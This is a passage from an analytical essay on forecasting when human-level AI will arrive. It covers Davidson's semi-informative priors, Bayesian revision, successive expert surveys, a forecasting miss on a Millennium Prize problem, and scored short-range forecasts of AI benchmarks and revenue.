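Both arguments were reasonable in 2013. Images and speech are both forms of perception, so the evidence for generality was still narrow, and nobody had shown that the method would work for long essays or mathematical proofs. Ignoring AlexNet's success altogether would have been harder to defend, because even someone who agreed with Marcus should have thought that success at least slightly more likely in a world where neural networks could do much more than in one where they couldn't.

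### Starting from the length of past effort

Bayes' rule requires a starting probability, and the 34% above was arbitrary. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) tried to derive a starting probability without judging any breakthrough. He imagined someone isolated since 1956 who had heard only how much labor and computing went into AI each year and that nobody had yet built AGI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

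Davidson began with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* failed attempts, it gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding. If each of the 64 years up to 2020 counts as a failed attempt, the chance for the following year is 1/66. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 through 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or 80%. That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

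Before any attempts have been made, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is unreasonably high for AGI in 1956. Davidson preferred a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If it is 1 in 300, the chance of success in the next year after *n* failed years is 1/(300 + *n*), and the probability of AGI by 2036 falls to 4%. His central estimate, which averages several versions of the model, was about 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

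At the end of 2012, after 56 years without AGI, Laplace's rule gives a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2050. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives about 10%, and Davidson's preferred range gives roughly 4% to 20%. Moving from 10% to 50% would take evidence that multiplied the odds by nine. On this approach, the experts who gave 2050 as their median date in 2013 were either already relying on a good deal of other evidence or too optimistic.

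AlexNet could still affect such a forecast indirectly. Davidson's central figure for 2036 rises from 4% to 15% if attempts are counted by growth in computing instead of by years. Computing grew very fast after 2012. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) cites an OpenAI analysis in which the computing used to train milestone systems had doubled every 3.5 months for six years, or about 20 times. By leading people to spend more on computing, the breakthrough may have greatly increased the number of attempts per year.

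A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an online summary of the model, objected that AI research has no clear "first trial" and that a probability for one is meaningless. Davidson had argued that the trials need not be literal, because the model is in effect a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take. But he acknowledged that the first-trial probability affects the answer more than anything else and that its value is highly subjective. His model is useful for showing what a forecast assumes, but it depends too much on that subjective value to show that the experts of 2013 were wrong.

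### What a run of revisions can show

Later forecasts provide a way to test whether experts revised enough without choosing a starting probability. A rational forecaster can't expect, on average, to raise or lower a probability later. Anyone who expects to give a higher figure next year already has a reason to give a higher one now.

Suppose, for example, that before the 2012 contest the imaginary researcher gave a result like AlexNet's an 80% chance if large networks are enough for HLMI and a 20% chance if they aren't, which came to 32% overall. If the result appears, her forecast of HLMI by 2050 rises from 34% to 47.5%. If it doesn't, her forecast falls to 27.6%. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the two new forecasts average 34%, her original forecast, because the fall is more likely than the rise but smaller.

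Forecasters who keep revising in the same direction may be revising too little each time. If they are repeatedly surprised in the same direction, their next forecast should allow for another such surprise. Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, described this experience in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of leading AI companies. She wrote that she kept being surprised by the speed of progress "no matter how often I update my predictions".

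Still, one series of revisions is weak evidence, because the rule against predictable revisions applies to the average over all the ways the future might have gone, and we see only one of them. If HLMI arrives in 2035, even a perfect forecaster who once gave it a 34% chance by 2050 must end at 100%, and most of the revisions along the way may well be upward.

A rational forecaster's chance of raising a forecast from one level to another is also limited. If they give an event a 34% chance, they have at most a 68% chance of later raising that to 50%. This is because the event should happen in half of the cases where the forecast reaches 50%, but in only 34% of all cases. A rise from 34% to 50% is therefore quite ordinary. A rise from 5% to 50% is more suspicious, since a rational forecaster who starts at 5% has at most a 10% chance of making one.

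As with calibration, a better test would follow one group's forecasts for many unrelated events. It would also use probabilities for a fixed year instead of median dates, which move later simply because time passes without the event.

### Revisions in the surveys since 2016

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the 2016 questions in 2022 and 2023, with these combined dates for a 50% chance:

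| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

(The original analysis of the 2016 survey put full automation at 2138.)

The HLMI dates changed substantially only once, in 2023. Drawing a straight line between each survey's 10% and 50% dates gives a rough chance of HLMI by 2047 of 34% in 2016, 33% in 2022 and 50% in 2023. Even a perfectly rational group could easily have made that change. The forecasts for full automation moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, so they don't show repeated revisions in the same direction.

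The pattern is still compatible with under-reaction. Large language models improved greatly between 2016 and 2022, yet the forecast HLMI date hardly moved until after ChatGPT made their abilities obvious. Perhaps researchers should have revised sooner, but they could also have reasonably thought that ChatGPT settled doubts earlier models had left open, such as whether a chatbot could be useful to ordinary people.

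The change in 2023 was too large to be explained by which researchers happened to be sampled. Among respondents who named years, chance alone would produce a shift that large about once in 10,000 times. The 2023 survey also added authors from four more publication venues, but their opinions were similar to those of authors from the original two. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that only 15% of those invited had responded, and that people unconcerned about AI's risks might have ignored the survey. That could bias the forecast date, but it would explain the change only if the people who didn't respond in 2023 differed from those who didn't in 2022.

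Forecasts of narrower tasks mostly moved the other way. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that 15 had moved later. This may not mean that researchers had been too optimistic, because the later surveys kept every task from 2016, including any that AI had already achieved. People asked how many years remain until AI achieves a task will usually give a future date even if AI has already achieved it, which makes the forecast look later for no good reason. In 2023, for example, respondents still gave a future date for winning at poker, which Levermore had already counted as achieved.

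Between 2022 and 2023, when this problem had less time to grow, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. Researchers' forecast for HLMI moved much more, by 13 years. They may have come to see the tasks as better evidence of general ability, or ChatGPT may have changed the general mood more than their detailed expectations.

### Other surveys of the distant future

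Gruetzemacher and his colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018, between the first two surveys in the table. They asked when AI could do various shares of the tasks people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human, and avoided the terms "AGI" and "HLMI". The median answers from 164 completed questionnaires gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of these tasks by 2043, and the same chance that it could do 99% by 2068.

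Even the 99% standard was somewhat easier to meet than the 2016 survey's, which covered every task, but its date was 12 years later than the 2056 that the 2016 respondents gave when asked for years. Forty-five of the 164 respondents had also attended a conference on human-level AI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that this group gave earlier dates than the others. There is no sign in the survey that mainstream researchers had moved toward earlier dates by 2018, which agrees with the results from the 2019 panel.

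Respondents expected the step from 90% to 99% of tasks to take as long as all the progress from 2018 to the 90% mark. They could therefore raise their expectations for most work considerably without changing their date for a machine that does everything.

The most recent large poll is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. In that survey, AGI meant a commercial system that could outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

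The experts' median date of 2050, which summaries will probably quote, assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. If AGI does arrive before 2100, the experts put the chance that it arrives before 2065 at 75%, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This is approximate, because the medians for separate questions need not come from the same person. The experts were also predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it first appears.

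That is later than the 2047 date from the 2023 survey, even though LEAP's AGI doesn't have to do physical work. The two groups differ too much for this to show that anyone had moved their forecast later, but it counts against the idea that each new expert survey gives an earlier date than the last.

LEAP also has an advantage over the other surveys because it asks the same people again. In mid-2025, panelists estimated AI's impact by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Nine months later, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Among those who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

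The news did not move all of these people in the same direction. We would expect a small average rise over nine months from a rational group that had seen somewhat more progress than it anticipated. If the average keeps rising with each repetition, there will be stronger evidence that they under-reacted, particularly the superforecasters, who moved most.

### The missed breakthrough in mathematics

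The clearest recent forecasting failure is in mathematics. Todd reports that when AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median date for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI Impacts published the survey in 2026, and that November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium problems, about 28 years ahead of the median date.

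If the chance was the same every year, a median of 2054 implied only about a 4% chance of success by November 2026. Other forecasters did little better. Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027. The first report on LEAP, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gives a median forecast of 60% by 2040 for the easier achievement of solving, or substantially helping to solve, such a problem. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of LEAP's experts put the chance of a solution by 2040 at around 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

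Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress, in July 2025. Todd notes that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Since 2012, Marcus had been making a version of the argument that experts should revise their forecasts only slightly, and in mathematics that argument had now proved badly wrong.

This error is better evidence than the HLMI dates that experts revised their forecasts too little. The 2016 respondents had also expected AI to need decades for difficult mathematics, and a similar group made the same kind of error after eight years of rapid progress. In December 2024, however, AI had not yet matched the best Putnam entrants, so the researchers could not have known about the earlier error. They could have noticed that AI's scores on hard mathematics tests were rising quickly, but a test with known answers is easier than an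 open problem, and Todd had expected that difference to matter more than it did.

### How accurate were short-range forecasts?

Forecasts for a single year can be checked soon, so many can be tested at once. Epoch AI scored 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. The website AI Digest had recruited these forecasters mainly through social media and its newsletter. They were unusually optimistic about the speed of AI progress, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

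| Measure | Score when forecasting began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning engineering; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
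| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Some people answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the starting scores to about 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. The forecasts were still impressive. They were almost exact for two tests, too high for one and too low for two. They were far too low for revenue and too high for public concern. Moving every forecast toward faster progress would have improved some and worsened others.

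The starting figure for revenue was several months out of date, but Epoch AI found that this explained only part of the error. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to $19 billion at most, but it nearly quintupled.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate in their short-range forecasts than those who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that two forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and disagree by decades about HLMI, because one thinks the tests capture most of what matters and the other doesn't. A good record on short-range forecasts is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's date for HLMI is right.

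Many prominent forecasts have been too optimistic. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and judged that four had failed because AI progressed more slowly than predicted. One was Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. He was right about how well neural networks would scale, but he expected them to replace a profession too soon. The site chooses the "loudest" predictions, so its record is weak evidence about typical researchers, but it does show that forecasters could overreact to deep learning as well as underreact.

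Todd's scoring covers the 18 months to October 2026, when most errors were in the opposite direction. He had expected the best score on FrontierMath to reach 32% by the end of 2026, but it was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had scored 53% by the end of 2025. Most panelists had predicted lower scores than he did on both tests. Forecasts of the wider economy were more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on total output or employment by then, and Todd judged them right.

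Another example is the length of tasks that AI can complete, which METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures by how long the tasks take a human expert. LEAP's experts expected the best model to manage 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed. Most of the progress the experts expected over eight months had appeared in under three weeks, although part of that jump reflects when METR happened to publish.

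Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. First, he misread test scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a later rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. Second, he was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and AI progress followed the new one.

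Only the first was clearly a reasoning error. If the two trends seemed equally likely in early 2025, a forecast halfway between them was sensible, even though it would be too low if the faster trend continued. By the end of 2025 Todd had changed his approach, and he reports that his forecasts then became more accurate.
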